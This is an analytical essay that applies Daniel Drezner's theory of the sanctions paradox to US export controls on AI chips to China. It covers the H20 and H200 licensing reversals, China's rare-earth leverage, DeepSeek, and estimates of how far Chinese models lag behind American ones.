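# Drezner's sanctions paradox and the effectiveness of US export controls on AI chips

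## Drezner's theory and the evidence for it

The sanctions paradox is that states most readily threaten their adversaries with economic pressure but win larger concessions from their allies. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner developed this theory in the late 1990s, when governments were using sanctions far more often than they had during the Cold War and most scholars thought sanctions were a poor tool. The theory is relevant to the US rules restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China because Washington and Beijing expect many disputes with each other. It addresses whether economic pressure changes what a government does, not whether a shortage of chips limits what Chinese developers can build.

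### Iraq and Israel

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999), which presents the argument at length, opens with two episodes from the early 1990s. In August 1990 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. All of Iraq's major trading partners cooperated, and Iraq lost roughly half its pre-war national product, far more than sanctions had cost any other country that century. Saddam Hussein's government still gave up no Kuwaiti territory, and a US-led coalition drove it out by force. The Security Council kept the sanctions in place after the war, but over the following years Iraq made concessions on UN demands only when military threats accompanied them.

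Israel, meanwhile, wanted US guarantees for $10 billion in loans. The George H. W. Bush administration delayed the guarantees, then refused to grant them until Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, and his party lost the election of June 1992. US and Israeli officials attributed the defeat to this refusal. In August, Yitzhak Rabin's new government accepted a settlement freeze in return for the guarantees. The United States had acted alone and without threatening force, and the cost to Israel was much smaller than the cost to Iraq.

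The contrast introduces Drezner's puzzle but cannot settle it, because the cases differ in other ways. The UN's demand that Iraq give up a conquered country was much larger than Washington's demand that Israel stop building houses. Israel also conceded only after voters had replaced the government that refused.

Drezner defines economic coercion as one government, the sender, disrupting or threatening to disrupt trade, aid or finance with another, the target, unless the target meets a stated political demand. If the target refuses and the sender carries out the threat, the result is deadlock, in which exchange stays disrupted and both sides bear the cost. A concession is a change of policy that the target would not have made without the pressure. Drezner thinks sanctions should not be judged by whether they restore the situation that existed before the offence, as earlier writers often did,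 because a partial retreat can still be worth more to the sender than the sanctions cost it.

### Why expected conflict cuts both ways

Drezner's theory depends on what he calls conflict expectations, meaning how often two governments expect to be in dispute with each other in future. These expectations affect the sender before it makes any threat. A threat is worth making only if the sender prefers deadlock to letting the matter drop, and in a deadlock the sender loses exports or influence. The sender has more reason to accept that loss when the target is a rival, because the rival's own losses weaken an opponent the sender will meet again, and showing firmness helps the sender's reputation in the next dispute. These benefits are small when the target is a friendly state. A government will therefore coerce an adversary even when the same losses would deter it from coercing an ally.

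The target makes a similar calculation, which makes an adversary of the sender more reluctant to concede than an ally. Conceding gives the sender something of value that it may later use against the target, which is the problem of relative gains. It also marks the target as a government that yields under pressure, and so invites more demands. An ally has less reason to worry about these dangers because it expects few serious disputes with the sender. It mostly weighs what it would lose in a deadlock against what it would lose by meeting the current demand.

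Drezner combines conflict expectations with the gap between what deadlock costs the target and what it costs the sender. That gives four predictions.

| Gap in costs | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large (target loses much more than sender) | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

A simple calculation, which is not Drezner's own, illustrates how one factor can produce all four. Suppose that in a deadlock the target loses *t* and the sender loses *s*. Each side counts a fraction *k* of the other's loss as its own gain, and the same fraction of the other's gain as its own loss, where *k* is between 0 and 1. Deadlock is then worth *kt* − *s* to the sender, and dropping the matter is worth zero, so the sender threatens only if *kt* exceeds *s*.

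For the target, deadlock is worth *ks* − *t*. A concession of size *c* passes from the target to the sender. The target loses *c* directly and feels a further loss of *kc* because a rival has gained, which makes (1 + *k*)*c* in all. It will prefer conceding to deadlock as long as that total is no greater than *t* − *ks*. The largest concession it will make is therefore:

*c* = (*t* − *ks*) / (1 + *k*)

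Suppose deadlock costs the target 10, and let *k* be 0.25 between allies and 0.8 between adversaries. If deadlock costs the sender 1, it will threaten either target. The ally will concede up to about 7.8 and the adversary up to about 5.1. If the sender's cost rises to 6, it no longer threatens the ally, because 0.25 × 10 is 2.5, which is less than 6. It still threatens the adversary, because 0.8 × 10 is 8, but it can extract at most about 2.9.

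In this set-up, the sender's threat works only if there is some rivalry. At *k* = 0 the sender would never prefer deadlock, so the target could ignore the threat. The sender does best with just enough rivalry to make the threat believable. With *s* = 1, a *k* slightly above 0.1 brings a concession close to 9. This fits Drezner's remark that senders do best when they care least about relative gains.

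Sanctions can last even when both governments calculate correctly. In the same example, suppose the sender makes a demand worth 7 that it cannot divide or reduce, and its cost is again 1. The ally grants the demand, but the adversary, whose limit is 5.1, refuses. The sender still prefers deadlock to backing down, so the sanctions stay.

### Statistics, the post-Soviet states and Korea

When Drezner wrote, scholars had two main explanations for why sanctions so often seemed to fail. In the first, which stressed domestic politics, leaders impose sanctions because voters want something done, and the target's rulers use the foreign threat to rally support and reward their friends. If this is right, unstable governments should concede more. In the second, sanctions are signals that work only when they warn of stronger measures, such as war or a wider embargo. Concessions should then grow with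 military threats, international cooperation and the sender's own costs.

In the book's fourth chapter, *Statistical tests*, Drezner compared the theories using the standard collection of 116 episodes assembled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. He mostly used political alignment as a proxy for conflict expectations, and examined both when senders resort to coercion and how much targets concede. The results favoured the conflict expectations model on both questions. The signalling account could not explain the variation in concessions, and the domestic account failed to explain when coercion began, though it did somewhat better on outcomes. Drezner had already reported strong statistical support for the same hypotheses in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998).

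Those results depend on how Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott coded sanctions episodes, and critics dispute the coding of many of them. The three also concede that they probably missed sanctions between lesser powers and sanctions that major powers imposed quietly for modest goals. Missing the quiet cases matters because those are where Drezner would expect allies to make concessions.

The collapse of the Soviet Union created something closer to a natural experiment. Russia made much the same formal demands of fourteen newly independent states and had economic leverage over them, including through energy supplies, trade and debt. Some of these states leaned towards Moscow, while others expected years of conflict with it. Drezner reports that Russia coerced its adversaries more often and at greater cost to itself, yet its allies conceded far more. Russia was far more powerful than any of the fourteen,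 so power alone could not explain the difference.

Drezner then applied Boolean analysis, which codes each condition as present or absent and looks for the combinations that go with an outcome. Targets made significant concessions when they did not expect conflict and Russia made no military threat, and only then. This counts against the view that sanctions work as a warning of force. But the method is fragile, as Drezner acknowledges, and with fourteen countries a single wrong coding could change the result. Concessions are also hard to identify, because a government that has chosen to side with Moscow may already want some of what Moscow is asking for.

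In *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, Hillebrand and Bervoets later judged that Drezner's model explained Russia's demands and the fourteen states' compliance in the 1990s quite well. They also noted that targets afterwards diversified their trade and energy links. They suggested that a less aggressive Russian strategy might have brought smaller gains in the short term but served Russia better in the long term.

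Drezner's last test compares US efforts to stop South Korea from building nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s and North Korea in the early 1990s. He estimates that refusing would have cost the two countries roughly the same. Washington threatened South Korea in private, and the South gave way. Members of the Clinton administration and the Security Council debated sanctions on North Korea in public, and the North made only limited concessions until the United States offered compensation. Washington could not compromise by lowering its demand, because it was defending a general rule against the spread of nuclear weapons.

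The pairing is good because the sender and the issue stay the same, but it does not fully isolate conflict expectations. South Korea's alliance with the United States made it less suspicious of Washington and also meant that Washington could withhold military aid. The records are thin too, since US files remained classified when Drezner wrote and nobody outside Pyongyang could say with confidence what its leaders were thinking.

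### Threats that never become sanctions

Drezner argues that so many scholars believed sanctions fail, even though allies do concede, because they were looking at unusual cases. Books on sanctions repeatedly discussed the League of Nations and Italy, the Western embargo on technology for the communist bloc, and the UN measures against Rhodesia, South Africa, Iraq and Serbia. Most of these were public confrontations between adversaries over demands that left no room for compromise. Disputes between allies are quieter. Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television, while Russia said much less about its pressure on Belarus and the Central Asian states, where it achieved more.

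The record may also miss threats that succeed. A target that prefers conceding to enduring sanctions, and believes the sender will act, should concede before the sanctions start. Both sides then avoid the harm of sanctions, and researchers may find no trace of the threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, noted that only five of the 116 standard cases ended at the threat stage. The compilers had scored four of them as complete successes.

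To find more such cases, Drezner turned to US disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. US law in these fields requires officials to make threats through formal procedures, which leave a record even when the target gives in. Other researchers had already coded the outcomes, and they counted a case as a success only if the target kept its promises.

| Subject of dispute | Ended at the threat | Success rate | Went on to sanctions | Success rate |
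|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Of the 195 episodes, 69 percent never reached sanctions, and coercion succeeded considerably more often in these than in the rest. The difference is statistically strong for the whole set and for the labour and environmental disputes, but for trade alone it just misses the loosest conventional threshold for significance. In the environmental disputes, even sanctions that were imposed succeeded about half the time. Elizabeth DeSombre, who compiled those cases, suggested that this was because many targets gave way within days of the first sanctions, once they saw that the threat was real.

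Disputes over fishing nets may not resemble disputes over territory. The political scientist Robert Pape had argued that economic disputes involve lower stakes and no prospect of war. Drezner replied that at least six statistical studies had found no sign that military threats help sanctions succeed, and that asking a country to rewrite its domestic law is a serious political demand. Higher stakes might also lower the success rates of both threats and sanctions without removing the gap between them. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is in security disputes. Drezner could offer only scattered examples of adversaries yielding to threats in such disputes. In 1990, for instance, the Bush administration tied a trade agreement with the Soviet Union to Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania.

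Drezner also disputed a test for selection bias that Irfan Nooruddin published in 2002. Nooruddin analyzed the standard data with a censored probit, a model that jointly estimates whether sanctions occur and whether they succeed. Drezner objected that the model had no threat stage and that it mixed success with duration, so a few very long embargoes, such as those on Cuba and North Korea, could drive the result. The first objection seems stronger, because a model without a threat stage cannot capture concessions made before sanctions are imposed.

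The 2003 figures do not separate allies from adversaries, so they do not directly test the sanctions paradox. They do support the related point that sanctions already in force are a poor sample of all economic coercion, because many of the targets most willing to yield do so before sanctions begin. Drezner noted that selection could also work the other way if governments keep quiet about sanctions they expect to fail.

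### What the theory leaves out

Drezner acknowledges several weaknesses. The model treats conflict expectations as fixed before the dispute begins, although sanctions can make two governments expect more conflict. Most of the statistical cases come from the Cold War, when the division of the world into two blocs may have shaped the results. Many pairs of states are neither formal allies nor long-standing enemies, so their expectations are harder to classify, and a researcher who classifies them after seeing the outcome can make the theory fit almost any case.

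The first weakness, that the model covers only a single round of bargaining, is probably the most serious for a dispute that lasts many years. Over that time, a target under pressure may come to see the sender as more hostile and may also find other suppliers. In the illustration, *k* would then rise and *t* would fall, and both changes shrink the concession.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave Drezner a recent case to compare with his theory. *My Theory Says Sanctions on Russia Won't Work*, a September 2025 article in *Foreign Policy*, pointed out that the threat of sanctions had not prevented the invasion and that more than 40 months of sanctions had not ended it. Drezner's book chapter *Lose-Lose* describes how Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, and within weeks the ruble fell from 75 to the dollar to 143. Forecasters expected the economy to shrink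 by 10 to 15 percent in the first year, but it shrank by about 2 percent, and Russia made no concessions. Russia's cuts in energy exports also failed to end European support for Ukraine.

Both failures fit what the theory predicts between adversaries. But they are weak evidence for its mechanism, because Drezner also attributes Russia's refusal to the value Vladimir Putin placed on controlling Ukraine. A leader who cares that much about the issue might refuse even without fearing future disputes.

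The full title of the *Foreign Policy* article includes the question of why Drezner wants the sanctions anyway. According to Ricottone's reading notes on Drezner's blog post from the same week, Drezner wants them because they uphold norms of sovereignty and reduce Russia's capacity to wage war. Reducing that capacity is denial, which can work even if the target never changes its policy.

By January 2026, low expectations of future conflict had become one of five conditions Drezner gave for successful coercion. The others, listed in his lecture slides *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (Drezner, 2026), are a well-defined demand, costs that fall on the target's elite, support from institutions, and no "black knights" (outside countries that replace the lost trade). He adds that great powers are the targets most able and willing to resist.

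In his 1999 book, Drezner advised that a country threaten its most damaging sanctions early, before the target can reduce its dependence, and fit the demand to its relationship with the target. He wrote that, other things being equal, Japan, South Korea or El Salvador would concede more to the United States than North Korea, Cuba or China would.

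## What the United States asked of China and what China conceded

Drezner's theory is about how a government responds to another government's demands. It is hard to find such a demand in the main US controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and the Biden administration later tightened the limits. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the controls' aim as creating the widest possible lead over China in AI.

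In public, officials described a narrower aim. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, as saying in Beijing in 2024 that Washington was concerned only with the most sensitive technology that could threaten US security. He denied that the United States was "containing or holding back China". For either aim, officials did not name any change in Chinese policy, whether on Taiwan, surveillance or military uses of AI, that would lead them to lift the controls.

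### Coercion and denial

The 2022 controls came with no stated political demand, so they were not economic coercion by Drezner's definition. In January 2026 Drezner listed three purposes that sanctions can serve: deterrence, coercion and denial. A government that wants to deter imposes sanctions now so that others will expect them next time. He sees some evidence that this works for nuclear non-proliferation and human rights, but considers the effect on great powers unclear.

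Denial means keeping a good out of the target's hands. In Drezner's account, it involves no demands and requires other countries' cooperation, which helps financial coercion but isn't essential to it. Drezner thinks denial is rarely possible because the target looks for substitutes, the governments imposing the ban fall out with each other, and companies have a reason to cheat, since the banned trade is ordinary business. He makes a partial exception for goods with monopoly suppliers, such as high-tech military equipment. Advanced AI chips come close to this exception because very few companies can make them.

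Only half of the sanctions paradox applies to export controls meant to deny China chips. The theory predicts that Washington will be willing to give up sales to hurt China that it would not give up to hurt a friendly state, and this should hold for the controls too. The prediction about concessions does not apply, because China cannot concede when Washington has asked for nothing. Beijing changed no major policy in response to the 2022 controls, but this is not evidence for the paradox or evidence that the controls failed. Whether they failed depends on what Chinese developers can build without the chips.

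Coercion and denial also conflict, because coercion requires Washington to be willing to lift a ban once China complies, while denial requires it to keep the ban whatever China does. Rhodium Group similarly distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on chipmaking equipment, from "transactional" ones, such as the limits on chip-design software that the Trump administration imposed and then withdrew during the trade war of 2025. Nvidia's H20 was the hardest chip to classify.

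### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just under the export limits that Washington tightened in 2023. It has too little computing power to be much use for training large models, but its fast memory makes it good at running existing ones. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the chip to China and raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. Shortly before, China had placed export controls on seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

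At first the ban looked like denial. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND recalled on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025 that the administration had argued the chip was too good. In July, however, the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant licences after all, and officials said for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had agreed to the licences in return for rare-earth magnets. Rhodium Group pointed out that this contradicted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told the Senate after trade talks in London that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

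The US government also took a payment from Nvidia. In a clip that ChinaTalk played, Trump said he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent in exchange for approval, and Huang bargained him down to 15. Nvidia is an American company, so the payment was not a Chinese concession. If China gave anything for the H20, it was access to rare earths that it had begun to restrict only that spring.

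Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from taking up the offer. Leicht mentions that officials warned against using the H20 and banned another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The controls had kept the H200 from China since Nvidia launched it, whereas Washington had blocked the H20 for only three months before allowing sales again.

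US officials seem to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and that the department had approved more than 879,000. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

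Far fewer chips arrived than Washington had approved. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter. By mid-November it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Even at $10,000 a chip, well below the usual price of an H200, $2.4 billion would have bought 240,000 chips, little more than a quarter of the approved number.

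Licence conditions or Nvidia's own supply may explain some of that gap. Beijing's reluctance probably explains some of it too, given how it had treated the H20. Washington was offering chips and Beijing had to decide how many to let in, a reversal of their usual positions. The US government got a share of the revenue, but neither government announced any change in China's AI or military policy in exchange.

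### Rare earths

China's pressure on the United States was closer to coercion in Drezner's sense. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls. In April 2025 it imposed controls on rare earths in response to Trump's tariffs. When the Commerce Department then issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls, Beijing restricted licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. Its demands were partly implicit, but each step responded to a specific US measure, so Washington could tell what might end the pressure.

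The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025, and Rhodium Group saw the H20 reversal as an implicit admission that China's controls worked. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea that autumn. China suspended its minerals ban and its newest rare-earth controls. Washington suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

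Drezner's sanctions paradox predicts that even adversaries will make moderate concessions when deadlock hurts the target much more than the sender. That was plausibly the case when the United States yielded to China, because a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory, while China loses only the income from selling them. The US concessions were also moderate, since Washington did not lift the controls on chipmaking equipment or allow unrestricted sales of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time.

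The fit is loose, though, because "moderate" has no fixed size and almost any partial retreat would count. It is also unclear how much of the US retreat China's pressure caused. Huang met Trump four days before Nvidia announced the H20 decision, and the administration had its own reason to allow sales, which was to stop Huawei from taking over the Chinese market. If it would have relaxed the ban anyway, China's pressure achieved little. If officials were telling the truth when they called the ban a bargaining chip, they gave up only something they had created in April to trade away. The reversal was a substantial concession only if the ban had been seriously meant to deny China H20s. The suspended blacklist rule is better evidence, because both governments withdrew measures as part of the same deal.

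Applying the theory also requires a single estimate of how much conflict the US government expected with China, but different parts of that government seem to have expected different amounts. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem", according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced new chip restrictions aimed at China. The theory would predict large US concessions based on Trump's words, but small ones based on the Commerce Department's actions. Drezner acknowledged this problem of after-the-fact classification in 1999.

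### Would selling chips give Washington leverage?

Lutnick said the point of allowing H20 sales was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. If China came to depend on both, Washington could later threaten to cut off access.

In his 1999 book, Drezner considered a general form of this argument, that a country should trade with a rival so the rival has more to lose in a later dispute. Supporters call this policy engagement. Drezner thought it only slightly better than containment, or long-term boycott, and expected neither to win much from adversaries such as China. Containment brings few concessions even when it is costly for the target. Engagement gives a country leverage only if it is prepared to cut off the trade, and an adversary that foresees this will limit its dependence.

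Drezner added that making an adversary more dependent increases its concessions only marginally. In the numerical illustration, each extra unit of loss that deadlock would cause the target raises an ally's largest concession by 0.8, but an adversary's by only about 0.56. Trade can also backfire. If it creates a group in the target country that favours accommodation, the leadership may push that group out and bring in hardliners.

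Chinese companies seem to want American chips. Rhodium Group judged that Nvidia's CUDA software remained far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, and companies would hardly have sought licences for 3.4 million chips unless they expected buyers. Leicht argues that continued purchases delay the close integration of Chinese chips with Chinese software. On this view, the purchases are a mistake that Chinese companies are making for short-term gain, and Washington should allow them. But Leicht also warns that each H20 China imports may free a comparable Huawei chip for export, and that chip would compete abroad with the American products that the administration wants other countries to adopt.

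China's government may not let the country's dependence on US chips grow. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asked on ChinaTalk how addicted the Chinese were willing to become and whether Washington could use that. Rhodium Group doubted that they would become very dependent, because Beijing's basic principle is not to leave the country's security and economy at the mercy of its main rival. In 2024, China's planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations, although it may not have enforced them.

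The US approach also gives Beijing a reason to keep funding Huawei. If Washington permits better chips whenever Chinese ones improve, each advance by Huawei gives China a better domestic chip and puts pressure on Washington to allow a better American one. Heim observed that China's large cloud companies were already buying Huawei chips as a hedge, because they did not know when Washington would cut them off again.

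The reply to Lutnick seems stronger over the long term. A threat to stop selling is believable only if Washington might carry it out. The H20 ban showed Chinese buyers that it might, which gave them more reason to look for other suppliers. Chip sales could still give Washington leverage for a few years, while Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. To use that leverage, Washington would have to follow Drezner's advice to threaten early and attach a specific demand. It attached no public demand on AI or military policy to the H200 sales.

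### The truce at the end of 2026

China's clearest concessions were on trade, in exchange for tariff relief and other parts of the truce. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Bessent said then that China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but had fallen behind on buying another $17 billion of farm goods, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). US officials also complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. In November a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from a May summit.

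The chip restrictions that the US Commerce Department announced that month covered Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. They again denied China access to chips without demanding anything in return. China's foreign ministry nevertheless called them "typical economic coercion", as Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported, and China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures. The meeting in Shenzhen did not resolve the dispute.

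Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end on 27 November. Instead, it extended the suspension on 24 November, keeping its leverage but putting off using it. The Straits Times notes that Xi has domestic reasons to want calm before a leadership congress in 2027. It also quotes Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, who said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips went further. At the start of December, the main parts of the truce were due to expire on 10 January, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again before then at the G20 summit in Miami.

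## DeepSeek and whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The best-known challenge to the chip controls as a means of denial came from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou. It released the language model V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in January 2025. Both performed close to the best American models, and anyone could download them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed this chip for China after the October 2022 controls. It was about as fast as the banned H100 but had slower links to other chips.

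DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. It multiplied roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure covers the final training run but not salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the chips. Even with those omissions, it was low enough to alarm investors, who had assumed that the best AI would need ever more hardware. On 27 January the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3 percent and Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. The controls seemed to be failing if a Chinese company could come this close with weaker chips.

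### Scarcity or a gap in the rules

Two days after the fall in share prices, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. American engineers could solve problems by adding chips, while DeepSeek's had to get more out of the chips they had. V3 contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each fragment of text. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are active at a time, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. V3 also compresses the data it holds in memory while it writes. For R1, DeepSeek relied heavily on problems whose answers a program could check, so it needed fewer people to rate the model's output.

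It is hard to tell how much of this efficiency came from chip scarcity. Google researchers were building mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, five years before the controls, and any company that wants to sell AI cheaply has a reason to save computing power.

Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied, or "forked", software projects related to language models in the periods around major US policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The study presents these results as associations, and Beijing was already promoting open-source software before the controls. The results suggest that Chinese developers changed what they worked on, but not that they advanced faster than they would have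 with more chips.

Another explanation for DeepSeek's success is a gap in the early controls. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department realised within about a month that the H800 fell within its October 2022 limits, but did not ban the chip for another eleven months. Without that delay, DeepSeek might have had to train on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* credits the company with real breakthroughs but attributes its success partly to Washington's early mistakes.

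DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, acknowledged that being unable to buy the best chips was a serious problem for the company (The Diplomat, 2025). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that developers everywhere need ever more hardware to make progress (ArnoldIT, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*, 2025). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound. A method that gets more out of each chip is most useful to whoever has the most chips, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can copy them.

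A shortage of chips probably pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. But it trained on chips that a tighter rule would have blocked, so its 2025 models are weak evidence of how a Chinese developer would fare under controls without such gaps.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

A related argument is that the controls are helping China build its own chip industry. Rhodium Group judged in 2025 that the October 2022 rules had "turbocharged" the country's drive for self-reliance. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, replies that Xi Jinping's policy of technological self-reliance predates the controls and is not a response to them. Spending figures support FDD on this point. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the Chinese government's planned support for semiconductors totals well over $150 billion for 2014 to 2030.

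The controls may have had more effect on Chinese companies. RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* argues that the controls led businesses to back a policy that the government had long wanted them to support. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a review for the Center for a New American Security, describes how this could work. Private firms had often preferred American technology because it was better, but once they could no longer count on getting it, they had a commercial reason to try Chinese suppliers. Chinese toolmakers learn by taking part in this work, because making a new chip requires factories, toolmakers, designers and software companies to solve problems together.

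Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that strict controls would now add little to this effort, because Beijing already expects that Washington could cut off its supply at any time. The argument is persuasive about the government but less so about companies, which were still trying to buy hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in 2026 and might put off switching while they could still get them.

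### Two meanings of "sanctions paradox"

Swarajya's November 2025 article *The Sanctions Paradox* argues that controls meant to hold back Chinese AI improved it instead. The article shares its main title with Drezner's book but does not mention him. HSToday's *The Semiconductor Sanction Paradox* makes a similar claim about chips.

Drezner's paradox concerns which governments threaten sanctions and which ones yield. Whether a government yields is a separate question from how well its country's industry adapts. The industry might adapt well to sanctions even as the government gave in to avoid more of them.

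Few writers on the chip controls cite Drezner. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) does, though it appeared before both the October 2022 controls and DeepSeek's models. It cites his 1999 book, alongside a work by David Baldwin, for the view that political relations between states matter more to the success of sanctions than economics does. This is only part of Drezner's theory, in which the costs of deadlock also matter.

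Park thinks this political view neglects companies, and offers a model in which sanctions backfire. In it, a government bans a dominant supplier from selling to a foreign customer that depends on it. The customer pays weaker suppliers to improve, so it has little reason to return when the ban ends unless the old supplier cuts its price. The government can prevent this only by keeping almost every potential supplier out of the market. Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on selling chipmaking materials to South Korea. The model supports something close to Swarajya's paradox, although Park cites Drezner for a different point. But it assumes that weaker suppliers can improve enough to be useful, which has been much harder for advanced AI chips than for most goods.

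DeepSeek's success is evidence about how well the controls deny China AI capability, because it indicates how far a Chinese developer could get with the chips it obtained. It doesn't test Drezner's claim about concessions, since the controls came with no demand for Beijing to meet, and China's government might have conceded nothing even if the company had failed.

China's spending on chips fits Drezner's expectation that adversaries would reduce their dependence on trade that the other side could cut off. In the earlier numerical illustration, if new suppliers halve the adversary's loss from a deadlock from 10 to 5, the largest concession it will make falls from about 5.1 to 2.3. Controls that Washington imposes only for denial may therefore use up leverage that it later wants for coercion.

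### How far behind are Chinese models?

Swarajya cited a 2025 estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. According to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI had come close to the leading US systems by July 2026 with its Kimi K3 model, despite having much less computing power. In late November, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

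The lag measures how good Chinese models are, but many things besides chips affect it. One is distillation, or training a model on a more capable model's answers. This saves computing power, so Chinese developers could stay close to the frontier even while the controls were hurting them badly. Yu describes allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips.

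The causes of delay are equally hard to separate at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, which missed its planned November release of the GLM-5.5 model. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which American companies had introduced themselves, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person expected Washington's new limits on renting chips in foreign data centres to push the release into early 2027 or later.

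Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with its plans told reporters that the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its computing power abroad. If each new model still arrived equally far behind American ones, and American models kept improving steadily, a one-year gap would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

This forecast is closer to a counterfactual than the other measures because it compares the same company with and without a supply of chips. But it is a prediction by unnamed people about a complete cut-off that had not yet happened. The forecast also makes Kimi K3 weaker evidence against the controls, since Moonshot evidently depended on computing power that the controls had failed to block.

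### Chinese chips and smuggled chips

Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of China's main AI chips in 2025, delivered about 60 percent of the performance of the H100, which Nvidia had launched in 2022. China also struggled to make such chips in large numbers. A source told CSIS that only about 20 percent of the chips on each silicon wafer at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, were fully functional. The Wire China noted that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies for Huawei despite the controls.

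Observers cited in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) blamed shortages of controlled equipment for bottlenecks and low yields at Chinese factories. This is fairly direct evidence that the equipment controls worked, because it identifies what the factories lacked. It doesn't show how many chips the factories would have made without the controls, since they would still have needed time to learn how to use the equipment.

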